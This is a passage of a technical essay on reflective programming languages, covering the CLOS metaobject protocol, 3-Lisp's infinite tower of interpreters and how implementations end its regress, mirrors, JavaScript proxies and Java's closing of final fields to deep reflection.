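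Most of these restrictions protect only programmers who have read them. If a program breaks one, the results are undefined under the specification, and the system may give no warning. Losh's first version put a method on `shared-initialize`, a function that sets up objects, and his examples ran correctly. He then found a sentence in the specification that forbids portable programs from doing this.

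CLOS does check one rule automatically. When a program defines a class, CLOS calls `validate-superclass`, which by default rejects most combinations of different metaclasses. Suppose someone defines a subclass of `user` and forgets the `:metaclass` line. The subclass would be a standard class with a monitored superclass, but part 2 of the example permits only a monitored class with a standard superclass. CLOS therefore reports an error, which prevents anyone from accidentally creating an unlogged kind of user.

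The protocol's designers were dissatisfied with their own rules. They wrote that they had found it hard to state precisely which extensions users could and could not write, because such a specification has to describe leeway rather than fixed behaviour.

### When the system may reuse an answer

Finding and sorting methods takes much longer than running a short method. Doing this work once and saving the result is faster, but a saved result could be wrong if a user has changed the rules for choosing methods. The protocol specifies what the result may depend on, so that the system can discard it when one of those things changes.

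A generic function called `compute-applicable-methods-using-classes` returns a list of methods and also a true or false value. True means that the classes of the arguments were enough to determine the list. The system may then reuse the list under five conditions, which LispWorks' *Generic Functions and Methods Dictionary* reproduces from the book:

1. The new arguments have the same classes as the old ones.
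2. Nobody has reinitialised the generic function.
3. Nobody has added or removed a method.
4. The ranked superclass lists of the classes named in the methods have not changed.
5. The ranked superclass lists of the arguments' classes have not changed.

A user's new rule for choosing methods must meet these conditions if it returns true. A rule that chose different methods in the morning and the afternoon would break them, because the system would keep using the morning's list. Such a rule has to return false, so that the system calls a slower function, `compute-applicable-methods`, or the programmer can override the upper layer and write a separate caching scheme. When a rule does return true, its list of methods must also match the one from `compute-applicable-methods`. Similarly, a new rule for ranking superclasses may depend only on the order in which the class and its ancestors list their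 direct superclasses.

These conditions let the system reuse its choice of methods, but it still has to run them. The logging method has to print every time a program reads a slot, even if CLOS looked up the method long ago.

The requirement to define methods before creating classes serves the same purpose. When a program creates the first class with a new metaclass, the requirement lets the implementation check which protocol functions have user-defined methods and bypass the others. Gabriel says an implementation will almost never call `slot-value-using-class` unless a user has defined a method for it.

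Extensions can also have stale caches. Losh let each monitored class name its own logging function, which subclasses inherited. He first thought of copying the function into each subclass when the program defined that subclass. But if someone later gave `user` a new logging function, the subclass `paid-user` would keep the old one. To handle this, the protocol lets a program register an object to be updated whenever a particular class changes. The program must register its own wrapper instead of the metaobject, because two independent extensions might otherwise register the same metaobject and interfere with each other.

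### The authors' case for open implementations

Programmers usually expect a language to hide its implementation. In *Beyond the black box*, Kiczales (1996) accepts this as a basic principle of software design but observes that many programmers break it to get acceptable speed. He thinks the principle needs to change and calls his alternative, open implementation, controversial.

Kiczales and colleagues argue that an implementer can't avoid favouring some programs over others. They compare two classes. `position` has two slots, `x` and `y`, and a graphics program creates many positions that each use both. `person` has a thousand slots for everything that might be known about someone, but each person uses only a few. An array suits `position` because it is compact and fast, but it would waste a lot of memory on `person`. A hash table would suit `person` better because it takes up space only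 for the slots in use.

Most implementations store slots in arrays, so a programmer who defines `person` gets a slow or bloated program even though the code is clear. With a simplified version of the protocol, the programmer can define a metaclass with new methods for the three functions that allocate an object, read a slot and write a slot. The definition of `person` then needs one extra line, and `position` still uses arrays.

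They considered two older remedies. A designer can keep the language simple enough for a compiler to optimise everything the language hides, which means giving up some high-level features. Or the designer can provide a list of hints for the compiler, but programmers will eventually need one that isn't on the list. A protocol lets them write the missing implementation strategy themselves. It can also keep the base language small, since features that only a few people want can be extensions.

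The argument for opening the implementation is strongest when the user knows something the designer can't, such as how many slots a typical `person` object will use. The argument for letting users change what programs mean is weaker. *Extensibility in Programming Languages* (Nicolajsen, 2025) reports that designers avoid extensible languages partly because programs written in them can be harder to understand and their users may split into groups with different dialects. Readers can see from the `:metaclass` line in a class definition that the class may behave unusually, but they still have to look up what the metaclass does.

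### The cost of an open implementation

Kiczales and colleagues concede that a simple version of the protocol would be too slow. Reading a slot should take about two memory reads, and calling a generic function each time takes far longer. They propose moving the work out of the common path, either by saving results or by doing more at compile time. They say that choosing methods then adds no overhead once the system has filled its cache. They describe slot access as harder to speed up, though the same approach applies.

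Some of the overhead occurs even without custom metaclasses. *A brief note about slot access cost in Common Lisp* (Kochmański, 2026) compares CLOS objects with structures, which are simpler records whose layout a program isn't allowed to change. Reading a structure's field can take a single memory reference, whereas reading a CLOS slot through its standard reader function takes a function call and a check that the object is up to date. The check is needed because someone may have redefined the class while the program was running.

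Custom slot access adds much more overhead. Nikodemus S. (2011), an SBCL developer, found that almost every kind of slot access ran about 17 times slower when users had defined their own methods for it. A patch cut the slowdown to about 4 times. These figures are only a rough guide, since they come from what he called a simplistic benchmark.

Vendors have sometimes departed from the protocol to make programs run faster. Programmers often read a slot through an accessor, a function the class definition creates for that slot. LispWorks' *Accessors not using structure instance protocol* (2009) explains that the vendor's accessors skip `slot-value-using-class` by default. The logging class would miss every read made through an accessor unless the programmer turned this optimisation off. Costanza's *AMOP question* (2014) discusses a test from that year in which four other implementations ran the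 custom method for reads made with or without an accessor. The logging class is useful for debugging but would be a poor security measure, because the protocol also includes a fast function that reads a slot's location directly.

Compilers that optimise a program while it runs offered a better way to reduce the overhead of reflection. Marr (2015), in *Zero-Overhead Metaprogramming*, describes work with Chris Seaton and Stéphane Ducasse on inline caches, which store the result of a lookup at the place in the program where it happened. They extended these caches to reflective operations and found no remaining overhead once the compiler had processed the code. Reflection therefore need not be slow, but Lisp systems without such a compiler don't benefit, and a logging method still takes time to print.

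### Combining independent extensions

Two extensions that work well separately may fail together. Kiczales and colleagues answer this concern with Ploy, where a programmer could load all the group's extensions at once and use them in the same program. They credit this to the protocol's locality. But the same group designed both the interpreter and the extensions, so Ploy is a favourable case.

When two extensions are combined in CLOS, the result depends on whether they add steps or replace them. If a metaclass inherits from two logging metaclasses, both `:before` methods run, and then the standard method returns the value. But if one metaclass stores slots in a file and another calculates them from other slots, both need to replace the standard method for reading a slot. CLOS runs the higher-ranked replacement first, and the other runs only if the first calls it, though neither author had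 any reason to plan for the combination.

SBCL's *wanted*, a request in the project's bug tracker, describes users merging two metaclasses from different libraries, one for persistent objects and one for computed slots. They had to combine the two slot-reading methods by hand, and one library provided a function to help them insert code at certain points. The request also estimates that a proposed addition to the protocol would make some of their customised classes ten times faster.

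The protocol rejects most mixtures of metaclasses until a programmer approves them by defining a method on `validate-superclass`. According to the specification, writing this method requires detailed knowledge of how both metaclasses work internally. CLOS relies on the programmer's judgment that they are compatible and cannot test whether that judgment is correct.

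## What stops the infinite regress?

Every interpreter in 3-Lisp's tower needs another interpreter to run it, so the tower has no last interpreter for the hardware to run. Yet 3-Lisp ran on real computers. Most stacks of interpreters do end. In des Rivières's example, a machine-language program runs a BASIC program, a microcode program runs the machine-language program, and the hardware runs the microcode.

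Metaobject protocols have no tower, but they have a different regress. Code that intercepts an operation, such as reading a slot, may use that same operation and so intercept itself forever. An infinite tower would have prevented this.

### Most levels only run standard code

When the user's expression `(+ 1 (* 2 3))` runs at level 0, the interpreter at level 1 processes it. The interpreter at level 2 processes level 1, so the only code it handles is the text of NORMALISE, REDUCE and their helpers. Level 3 and every level above it handle that same text. Des Rivières calls a level boring if it processes only this standard code. An implementation can leave out the boring levels because their behaviour is predictable.

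A program's degree of introspection measures how reflective it is. The degree is the smallest number *m* such that, when the program runs at level 0, every level above *m* is boring. An ordinary program has degree 1, because level 1 handles the user's code and the levels above it handle only standard code. The earlier example `(+ 11 (three))` has degree 2, because THREE is a reflective procedure whose body runs at level 1, so level 2 has to process it.

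For degree 3, a reflective procedure has to use another reflective procedure in its body:

`(define FOUR (lambda reflect [[] env cont] (cont ↑(+ 1 (three)))))`

The program `(+ 11 (four))` gives 15. The body of FOUR runs at level 1. Level 2 reaches `(three)` while processing that body, so the body of THREE runs at level 2.

| Level | User code that runs here | What the interpreter at this level processes |
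|---|---|---|
| 0 | `(+ 11 (four))` | |
| 1 | the body of FOUR | `(+ 11 (four))` |
| 2 | the body of THREE | the body of FOUR, and standard code |
| 3 | none | the body of THREE, and standard code |
| 4 and above | none | standard code only |

Suppose someone writes an interpreter in machine code, which des Rivières calls G, that can run any program of degree 1. Writing G is not difficult, because 3-Lisp without user-defined reflective procedures is a small language much like Scheme. But G cannot run `(+ 11 (four))` directly, because the body of FOUR has to run as part of a 3-Lisp interpreter, and G is closed machine code with no place for it.

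We can fix this by putting explicit copies of the 3-Lisp interpreter between G and the program. Each copy lowers the degree by one. In the table, the highest level that isn't boring is level 3. If we count from the interpreter at level 1 instead of from the program, level 3 becomes level 2, so this interpreter has degree 2. Likewise, the interpreter at level 2 has degree 1, and G can run it. A program of degree 3 therefore needs two explicit interpreters above it, at levels 1 and 2, with G in the place of level 3. With only one, G would have to run a program of degree 2 and would fail on reaching THREE. In general, a program of degree *n* needs *n* − 1 explicit interpreters.

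Some programs have no finite degree. If the body of a reflective procedure only calls the same procedure, each call runs one level higher, without end. Des Rivières compares this to an ordinary procedure that calls itself forever. Nobody expects an implementation to finish such a program, so an implementation of a reflective language has to finish only programs of finite degree.

### Creating a level only when a program needs it

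Usually the only way to find a program's degree is to run it. Des Rivières first describes a crude method, in which G assumes that the degree is 1 and starts the program. If the program reaches a reflective procedure that G can't handle, G restarts the whole computation with one more interpreter between itself and the program, and it repeats this until nothing goes wrong. The method works for any finite degree, provided that G records the program's interactions with the outside world and replays them after each restart. But every extra interpreter typically slows the program by orders of magnitude, and the program stays slow to the end even if its only reflective call was in the first line.

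Level-shifting avoids both the restart and the permanent slowdown. G runs the program directly until it reaches a user-defined reflective procedure. It then constructs the state the next interpreter up would be in if it had been running from the beginning, and continues from there.

That state has three parts. The expression is the body of the reflective procedure. The environment comes from the procedure's closure, with the parameters added. The continuation is the work pending at a level that never ran, and G can make it from scratch because NORMALISE and REDUCE call each other only as their last step, leaving no work pending. If the upper interpreter had been running all along, its continuation would still be the one it started with, which prints a result and waits for more input.

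CATCH, the escape operator from the earlier example, shows how G returns to a lower level. G begins by running `(+ 2 (catch punt ...))` directly, in the place of level 1. When it reaches `catch`, it shifts up and runs the body of CATCH in the place of level 2. The body immediately calls NORMALISE on the multiplication. G detects that this is the standard NORMALISE, checks that the three arguments are of the right kind, saves the level 2 continuation, and takes over the multiplication. This returns G to the place of level 1, so the extra level lasted only while the user's code ran there.

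In des Rivières's code, the whole tower above G is a list. Shifting down puts a continuation on the front of the list, and shifting up takes one off. The last item is an integer that identifies the first level no program has touched, and it represents that level and the infinitely many above it. If G uses up the saved continuations and has to go higher, it makes a new one and adds 1 to the integer.

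### Code that acts later

Shifting down is harder to justify than shifting up. Once a user's code has run at a higher level, des Rivières warns, "there is no telling what might have been done there". The code may have planted what he calls a time bomb, which will go off later. G must rule this out before it stops running a level explicitly. It can safely ignore any number of boring levels, but only if it can return to a level the moment that level becomes interesting again. He thought it would be very difficult, in general, to determine whether shifting down is safe.

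Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, give an example that they credit to des Rivières. It uses Brown, the successor to 3-Lisp described earlier:

`(call/cc (lambda (k) (cons (k '2) (k '3))))`

Here `call/cc` captures the level 0 prompt's continuation, which prints a value and waits for input, and names it `k`. The procedure `cons` joins two values into a pair. To get the first value, Brown evaluates `(k '2)`, which prints 2 and brings up what looks like the usual level 0 prompt, but the unfinished `cons` is still pending one level up.

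The user could work at this prompt for hours without noticing anything unusual. Normally, `(exit 'foo)` would end level 0 and bring up the level 1 prompt. This time `foo` becomes the first half of the pair, Brown moves on to `(k '3)`, and the user sees 3 and another level 0 prompt. After `(exit 'bar)`, Brown finishes the pair and prints `(foo . bar)`.

3-Lisp can handle this kind of waiting work because a saved continuation does nothing until the level below returns a result. Returning a result is one of the events that make G shift up, so G reaches the right level before the waiting work resumes.

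The argument depends on ignoring 3-Lisp's operations for altering existing data structures. Des Rivières leaves them out for simplicity and refers readers to the 3-Lisp manual for an implementation that handles the full language. With such operations, a program might alter the stored definition of NORMALISE. The levels that G treats as boring would then stop running the standard code, and this could happen without the use of a saved continuation. An implementation would have to check for altered data as well as for returning results.

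### Describing the tower without reflection

Defining exactly what the tower means is a separate problem from running it. According to Wand and Friedman, earlier descriptions either relied on reflection, which they were supposed to explain, or described an implementation step by step. They wanted a denotational semantics, which mathematically defines each expression's meaning in terms of its context. They wrote theirs in Scheme, almost entirely without assignment or captured continuations, so a reader doesn't need to understand reflection first.

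Their interpreter takes an expression, an environment, a continuation and a metacontinuation, the record of work waiting at all the higher levels. A metacontinuation is in effect a pair. Its first part is the continuation of the next level up, and its second part is the metacontinuation for everything above that. Wand and Friedman can therefore define the whole tower in one equation. If *K* is the continuation that each level starts with and *T* is the tower, then, leaving aside the level numbers in the prompts:

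*T* = pair(*K*, *T*)

The equation defines *T* in terms of itself, but this doesn't cause endless computation. Each pair is a function, and Scheme computes the next pair only when a program reaches the one before it, so a program that stays at or below level 2 doesn't make Scheme build the rest.

They also considered a simpler definition with no metacontinuation, in which an interpreter calls the one below it like an ordinary procedure and waits for the answer. This definition fails because, in all the standard mathematical models, it gives the tower the same meaning as a program that runs forever and produces nothing. So an infinite number of levels can be harmless, depending on how the definition connects them.

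The semantics has limits too. It leaves out the store, the part of a computation's state that assignments change; des Rivières set aside something similar. Brown also keeps the interpreter's rules fixed, so the equation can use the same starting continuation at every level.

### Compiling a tower into one program

Even a finite tower of interpreters is slow. *Collapsing Towers of Interpreters* (Amin and Rompf, 2018) describes Python code running on an x86 runtime, which runs on an x86 emulator written in JavaScript, on a computer with an ARM chip. Amin and Rompf set out to collapse such towers by turning all the interpreters and the user's program into one program that does the same job directly.

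An interpreter becomes a compiler if it writes out an instruction for each operation instead of performing it. For a small Lisp called Pink, Amin and Rompf wrote an interpreter that can do either, depending on a parameter. To collapse a tower of interpreters, they set only the one closest to the user's program to write instructions. The others run normally and only carry out that interpreter's steps, so none of their own work ends up in the instructions it writes.

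*Collapsing Towers of Interpreters* tests this with a factorial program. Running it through several layers of Pink interpreting Pink produces the code of the factorial program with nothing added. The paper states this as a general property of Pink and supports it with tests, but not a formal proof. If one of the interpreters has a modified rule, the compiled program includes extra instructions for that rule. For instance, when an interpreter logs each use of the variable `n`, the compiled factorial program contains three added calls to the logging function.

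Purple, a fully reflective language, has a conceptually infinite tower, so there is no outermost interpreter to start from. Before running one of its interpreter's procedures, such as the one that looks up variables, Purple checks whether the procedure is built in, compiled, or uncompiled. If a programmer has replaced it with uncompiled code, the next level up has to interpret that code, which may require going higher still. If the procedure is built in or already compiled, Purple runs it as a black box, without going up another level. This is the same principle as with boring levels, applied to one procedure at a time.

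In a small benchmark that computed the factorial of 9, compiled code in Purple ran about 234 times as fast as interpreted code. With an interpreter modified to count certain operations, compiled code ran about 125 times as fast.

In exchange for this, Amin and Rompf gave up some of Black's flexibility. Purple's levels have separate environments but share a single continuation, so programs can't rearrange the tower as they can in Black. Compiled functions also keep the rules they were compiled under, even if a programmer later undoes a change to those rules at a higher level. For example, if a programmer compiles the Fibonacci function under the earlier lookup rule that counts uses of `n`, computing the seventh Fibonacci number adds 102 to the count. After the programmer restores the original rule, the compiled function keeps adding 102 until it is recompiled.

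### A logger that logs itself

Chiba, Kiczales and Lamping (1996), in *Avoiding Confusion in Metacircularity*, describe the regress that affects metaobject protocols. Their example is a CLOS metaclass that keeps a history of every read and write. The class `point` has two slots, `x` and `y`, and the metaclass adds a third slot, `history`, to hold the log. In their simplified version of CLOS, the method for reads looks like this, with minor changes:

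```
(defmethod do-get-slot ((c history-class) object slot-name)
  (set-slot object 'history
    (cons (list 'get slot-name)
          (get-slot object 'history)))
  (call-next-method))
```

The logging method is supposed to add an entry to the front of the history and then let the standard method read the slot. Suppose a program reads `x`. To add the entry "get x", the logging method has to read the old history. But `history` is a slot of the same object, so CLOS calls the logging method again to log that read, and this call also has to read `history`. The calls repeat without ever reaching the standard method, so the program never gets the value of `x`.

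Denker, Suen and Ducasse (2008), in *The Meta in Meta-object Architectures*, explain why a tower of interpreters doesn't have this problem. In a tower, each reflective procedure belongs to a particular interpreter. A logger for level 0 runs at level 1, and when it reads its own data, the interpreter at level 2 performs the read. Nobody has added a logger at level 2, so the read isn't logged. The tower was too slow for practical languages, so their designers replaced it with metaobjects. A metaobject's code runs in the same system as all the other code, and nothing marks it as one level up.

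### Making an exception

The usual fix is to have the logging method first check whether the slot is `history`. If it is, the method skips the logging and calls the standard method, so the loop ends after one step.

CLOS needs a similar exception even when nobody has extended it. To find where an object keeps a slot, the system consults the object's class. The class is also an object and keeps its list of slots in one of its own slots, so the system must first consult that class's own class. For ordinary classes that is `standard-class`, which is an instance of itself, so the search would never end. An implementation can avoid this by treating the standard classes as a special case. When it recognises one, it runs built-in code that already has the location and calls no function a user could extend.

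Chiba and colleagues accept that such tests work but call them ad hoc, hard to reason about and not effective in general. The logger's test also doesn't stop CLOS from listing `history` along with `x` and `y` when a program asks for the slots of `point`. A debugger would display `history`, and other programmers might start to rely on it, although it is only a detail of how the logger works.

### Separate layers

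In their view, the loop results from confusing two kinds of slot. The user of `point` wants slots with a history, and the author of the logger wants plain slots to store that history in. CLOS has one object and one reading operation for both.

They first consider two partial solutions. One stores the histories of all points in the class metaobject, which ends the loop but makes the programmer write code to match each object with its history. The other comes from Tiny CLOS, a simplified research version of CLOS that has numbered fields underneath its slots. The logger can keep its history in a field, where code that uses slots won't see it. But Tiny CLOS has only two layers, and storing the points in a database as well would take three: plain storage, database storage on top of it, and logging on top of that.

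Their own solution, the meta-helix, allows any number of layers and uses ordinary slots in each. When a program defines `point`, the metaclass creates a second class, `point*`, with the slots `history`, `x` and `y`. In the runtime version, a `point` object contains only a tag and a link to a `point*` object, which holds the data. The logging method follows the link and reads `history` there. `point*` is a plain class, so CLOS doesn't call the logger again. A request for the slots of `point` lists only `x` and `y`. In another version, a compiler replaces every use of `point` with code for `point*` before the program runs.

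The layers must stay separate. Although `point` looks like an extended `point*`, making it a subclass would cause it to inherit the `history` slot, and the confusion would return. Chiba and colleagues also point out that the meta-helix removes only accidental circles. If a programmer mistakenly builds the history class out of history classes, the translation never ends.

### Keeping track of the level

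A careful reader can find the logger's loop in a few lines of code. Denker and colleagues found one that was much harder to see. In Squeak, a version of the language Smalltalk, they set the system to beep whenever a program added an item to a common type of collection. The whole system froze, because Squeak's sound software adds an item to such a collection each time it plays a sound, so each request to beep triggered another. The code they had attached didn't show this, since it only requested a beep. When they switched to a more basic beep that avoided the sound software, everything worked.

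They restored the piece of information the tower had supplied, the level of the running code. They could instead have given the beeper its own copy of all the library code it needs, but copies take up space and go out of date, and it is hard to determine which methods to copy.

In their system, each thread, or separate line of execution, has a numbered level, and ordinary code runs at level 0. A programmer who intercepts an operation can state the level at which the interception applies, which is level 0 for the beeper. When a program adds an item at level 0, the system raises the thread's level to 1 and starts the beep. The sound software then adds its own item at level 1, where the beeper doesn't apply, so the addition goes ahead without another beep. The system lowers the level again when the beep ends, even if an error interrupts it. A new thread starts at the level of the thread that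 created it, since otherwise a beeper could start a thread at level 0 and bring back the loop.

A programmer can add as many levels as they like, and the system creates them only on demand. Denker and colleagues used a second interception, set to level 1, to record what was adding items while the beeper ran. This record led them to the method in the sound software that had caused the freeze. Without a level 1 interception, nothing records what the beeper does. Observing the code at any level requires another level above it, so the code at the highest level is always unobserved.

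The code that raises and lowers the level can't safely use the ordinary library, because someone might have intercepted the library too. Denker and colleagues therefore copied every library method this code needs and edited the copies to call only one another. They had rejected this remedy for the whole system, but here they needed it for only a small amount of code.

Keeping track of levels also takes time. The total time for 100,000 calls to an intercepting method that did nothing rose from 34 to 614 milliseconds. The relative slowdown is smaller when the method does real work, at 64% for the beeper and about 6% for a method that made a thousand further calls. Unlike the meta-helix, this approach doesn't hide extra slots from other programs. Denker and colleagues left hiding them for future work.

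### Where each regress ends

Each of these solutions ends the regress at something fixed that runs without further interpretation or interception. They differ in what that fixed part is and in what must be true for it to work.

| Solution | Where the regress ends | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Level-shifting | the machine-code interpreter G | G can detect every point where control leaves the standard code, and programs don't alter that code |
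| Wand and Friedman's semantics | Scheme, which supplies levels on demand | the interpreter's rules are the same at every level |
| Purple | built-in and compiled procedures | a built-in procedure gives the same results as interpreting its definition would |
| Special tests | the standard methods | the programmer has found every case that loops |
| Meta-helix | plain classes | the extension's author sends each operation to the right layer |
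| Level tracking | the copied library methods | every interception that could loop has a level, and nobody intercepts the copies |

An implementation of the tower can skip infinitely many levels only because they all contain the same interpreter until someone changes one, so a description of one level describes the rest. One description doesn't cover every step when a program improves the program that will improve it next, or when a prover has to trust a different prover, because each step may introduce something new.

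## Which levels did language designers keep fixed, and why?

3-Lisp keeps some things fixed, even though a program can always run code one level higher in its tower. Every level runs the same interpreter, so anything that interpreter leaves out is missing at every level. Smith left out most of these things by choice, and one because nobody knew how to describe it. Later designers closed off more to programs, and Java's designers are still closing off something they opened about twenty years ago.

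### What 3-Lisp leaves implicit

A reflective procedure receives only its arguments, the environment and the continuation. According to des Rivières, the interpreter does not expose input and output, error detection and handling, garbage collection (the recovery of memory a program no longer needs), or the structural field, the store of all the data structures inside the machine. A program can still print a word or build a list, but it can't change how the printer or the store works, because no reflective procedure receives either one as an argument.

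The 35 or so primitives are closed too. When REDUCE reaches an addition, it performs an addition one level up. The interpreter at level 2, which runs that line of REDUCE, does the same, and so does the one at level 3. Smith describes each level as passing the job to the level above until the addition happens and the answer comes back down. In a real implementation, machine code does the adding, and no 3-Lisp code on any level describes how.

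Smith calls this absorption. An interpreter absorbs a feature if it implements the feature by using that same feature. He compares this to how logicians define "and", where "P and Q" is true exactly when P is true and Q is true. The definition is correct, but someone who didn't already understand "and" would learn nothing from it. Likewise, an interpreter that uses addition to implement addition contains no steps for adding that a program could inspect or replace.

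What a program can change therefore depends on the theory of the language that the designer built into the interpreter. Smith claims only that his architecture can make explicit whatever that theory describes. He notes that a designer could extend the theory by passing the structural field through the interpreter as another argument, which would give reflective procedures access to storage as well.

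A 3-Lisp program can refer to the data structures that a process works on, but not to the process itself, which is the activity that runs the whole tower. Smith had no remedy for this limit, which he explained by saying that "we have no theory of what a process is".

In another respect, Smith thought 3-Lisp was too open. A program can take apart the internal structure of any procedure or continuation it obtains, and he called this access far too fine-grained. Even BOUND, which only checks whether a name has a value, has to deal with a continuation. He suggested that in a future dialect each reflective procedure could specify which parts of the state it would receive.

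### Mirrors

Most languages with reflection have no tower. In Java or Smalltalk, a program gets an object's class from the object and then gets information about its methods from the class. Bracha and Ungar (2004), in *Mirrors*, argue that ordinary objects and classes shouldn't provide this information. They propose separate objects called mirrors, through which a program inspects or changes other objects. Mirrors first appeared in Self, which Ungar had helped design, and later in Strongtalk, a version of Smalltalk that Bracha had worked on.

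A program usually gets an object's class by calling a method on the object, such as `myCar.getClass()`. With mirrors, it calls `Reflection.reflect(myCar)` and gets the class from the mirror that call returns. All reflection then goes through one entry point, which a developer can withhold.

Suppose a developer wants to put a Smalltalk program on a phone with little memory. Every program uses classes, and Smalltalk classes can add methods to themselves, which requires a compiler. To leave the compiler out, the developer needs a difficult analysis to establish that no part of the program will ever add a method. With mirrors, the developer only has to check whether the program mentions the mirrors' entry point. If it doesn't, the developer can leave out the whole reflective system. Bracha and Ungar add that being able to switch reflection on and off in a running program is useful for security.

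Developers can still inspect a program that has no reflection. Ungar was building Klein, a new virtual machine for running Self programs. Klein had no reflective facilities of its own, but its developers debugged it from a separate Self process, using mirrors that communicated with Klein over a network connection.

Mirrors also protect encapsulation, the practice of hiding how an object works so that its author can change it later. In one of Bracha and Ungar's examples, a program gets a car's class and then uses the class to look up how many cars it made in 1999. If the real car is on another computer and the program has only a local stand-in, `getClass` returns the stand-in's class, which can't provide that number. The program fails because it relied on a detail of the implementation. In the 2010 blog post *through looking glass darkly*, Bracha says the line between a program and its reflection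 is most blurred in Smalltalk and CLOS, where the same class both creates objects and provides information about itself.

Strongtalk also prevents a program that changes itself from running half-edited code. The program edits copies of its code and then installs all the finished copies in a single step. This matters because several changes may be consistent only once all of them are made.

Separating reflection from ordinary code is awkward when a task needs both. For example, a list might print as "A List containing (a Car, a Truck)". The word "List" is the name of the object's class, which is reflective information, and the rest comes from iterating over the list as usual. In a mirror system, the printing code has to switch between the two.

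### Proxies and frozen objects

JavaScript lets a program redefine how an object behaves but restricts the results. *On the design of the ECMAScript Reflection API* (Van Cutsem and Miller, 2012) describes the mechanism, using JavaScript's official name, ECMAScript. A proxy is an object that stands in for another object, its target. The programmer supplies a handler, whose functions run when a program reads, writes or deletes a property of the proxy. If the handler has no function for an operation, the operation goes straight to the target. A handler can log every write, like the CLOS logging class, but for a single object. Operations on objects without proxies run at their usual speed.

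JavaScript also lets a program freeze an object. From then on, the object's data properties keep their values, and nobody can add or delete properties. Other code can rely on this, for instance by reading a value once and keeping a copy without ever checking it again. But if a frozen object is behind a proxy, the handler might return a different value each time. Van Cutsem and Miller (2013), in *Trustworthy Proxies*, deal with this conflict between proxies and guarantees. The example below is adapted from *frozen proxies*, a worked example by Van Cutsem:

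```
const target  = Object.freeze({ x: 0 });
const handler = {};
const proxy   = new Proxy(target, handler);

proxy.x;                                   // 0
handler.get = function () { return 1; };
proxy.y;                                   // 1
proxy.x;                                   // TypeError
```

The first read returns 0 because the handler is empty and the request goes to the target. The program then gives the handler a `get` function that returns 1 for every property. Reading `y` now returns 1, though the target has no `y`. An ordinary frozen object could also return a value for `y` by inheriting one from another object.

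For the last read, the runtime calls `get` and receives 1. It then looks up `x` in the target and finds the value 0 in a property that nobody can rewrite or reconfigure. Because the values differ, the runtime throws an error instead of returning 1 to the program. It also throws an error if a handler reports that it has deleted a property that the target guarantees to keep. MDN's *Meta programming* documentation confirms that JavaScript checks these guarantees against the target. By contrast, the 1991 CLOS protocol relied on programmers to follow most of its rules for portable programs.

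The check requires a true description of the target. If the target is an ordinary object, the language enforces the freezing. If the target is another proxy, the runtime has already checked that proxy's results against its own target. The chain has to end at an ordinary object, because a programmer can make a proxy only for an object that already exists.

A handler can still block requests. Van Cutsem and Miller use this to build revocable references. One program gives another a proxy for a valuable object and can later make the proxy stop forwarding requests.

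Handlers cannot intercept some operations, such as `===`, which tests whether two references point to the same object. Programs need `===` to give the same answer every time, without giving either object access to the other. The runtime therefore compares the objects without calling any handler.

An earlier design, described in *Proxies* (Van Cutsem and Miller, 2010), was more restrictive. A proxy had no target, so the runtime had nothing to check the proxy's answers against. The easiest way to protect frozen objects was to prevent proxies from imitating them. In *Extensible and Proxies*, a 2011 mailing-list discussion, Allen Wirfs-Brock objected that proxies then couldn't fully imitate built-in objects such as arrays. He asked whether forbidding behaviour that broke no guarantee was as bad as failing to enforce the guarantee. Van Cutsem and Miller later wrote that the ban had severely restricted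 the uses of proxies, and the new check allowed them to lift it.

### Java closes its final fields

In Java, the keyword `final` marks a field that a program is supposed to set only once. Pressler and Buckley (2025), in *JEP 500*, a formal proposal for changing Java, show how reflection gets around it. Slightly shortened, their example is:

```
class C { final int x;  C() { x = 100; } }

Field f = C.class.getDeclaredField("x");
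f.setAccessible(true);
C obj = new C();        // obj.x is 100
f.set(obj, 200);        // obj.x is 200
```

Deep reflection ignores the restrictions that a class places on its own fields. Java's designers extended it to final fields in version 5 to help serialization libraries, which save objects as data and rebuild them later. To rebuild an object, such a library has to fill in its fields without running the code that normally creates it. Pressler and Buckley now call the decision "a poor choice".

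Few programs change final fields, but because some code might, Java can't treat any final field as constant. This rules out certain optimisations, such as calculating an expression once and reusing the result for the rest of the run.

Deep reflection also makes programs harder to reason about. *JEP draft* (Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold, 2023) describes a counter that starts at 0 and has methods only for adding and subtracting 2. The number is in a private field, so a programmer should be able to read this one class and conclude that the counter is always even. With deep reflection, the programmer would also have to check every library in the application. Even a serialization library written in good faith can make the counter odd, by rebuilding it from a file that contains a 7.

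Java's designers are closing final fields in the same three steps that they used for the internal parts of the JDK, Java's standard software kit. Buckley (2026), in *JEP 500*, a set of slides from February 2026, compares them:

| Step | JDK internals | Final fields |
|---|---|---|
| Allow access by default, with a warning | version 9 | version 26 |
| Refuse access by default | version 16 | no release number yet |
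| Ignore the temporary option that relaxes the rule | version 17 | no release number yet |

Version 26 therefore still makes the change, and the warning names the field and the code that altered it, as Oracle's *Preparing for final Field Mutation Restrictions* shows. In May 2026, Inside Java's *Quality Outreach Heads-up* still described the errors as coming later. The designers could restrict new features sooner because no existing programs depended on them. Deep reflection has never been able to change the final fields of records, a kind of class that became standard in version 16.

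Even after the last step, an application's developer will be able to permit such changes with an option that names the code allowed to make them. A library can't grant itself this permission. Pressler and colleagues argue that the developer answers to the application's users, whereas a library's author does not. A library may also have come with another library without the developer knowing, so including it doesn't count as consent.

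Java makes an exception for serialization libraries. They can use a special interface to set final fields while rebuilding an object, but only if the object's class is declared serializable. Java can therefore treat the final fields of all other classes as permanent.

These rules don't stop a program from, for example, altering the file that contains a class before Java loads it. Pressler and colleagues leave such protection to the operating system, on the principle that the infrastructure that provides a component is best placed to protect it.

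### Could they have opened these levels?

Language designers gave several kinds of reasons for keeping a level fixed. Some were that programs could not be allowed to modify the level at all, but most were only that the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

| Reason | Example | Could designers have opened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | 3-Lisp's primitives | Any one of them, but not all of them at once |
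| No theory to build in | the running process in 3-Lisp | Not without a theory of what a process is |
| Speed | final fields in Java | Yes, and Java did for many versions |
| Encapsulation | the class of an object in a mirror system | Yes, as most object-oriented languages do |
| Security | `===` in JavaScript | Yes, but programs could no longer rely on the answer |
| Understandable programs | private fields in Java | Yes, at the cost of checking the whole program |

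Termination requires a fixed part, but it doesn't determine which part. Smith could have written addition as a 3-Lisp procedure that repeatedly adds 1, in which case adding 1 would have been the primitive.

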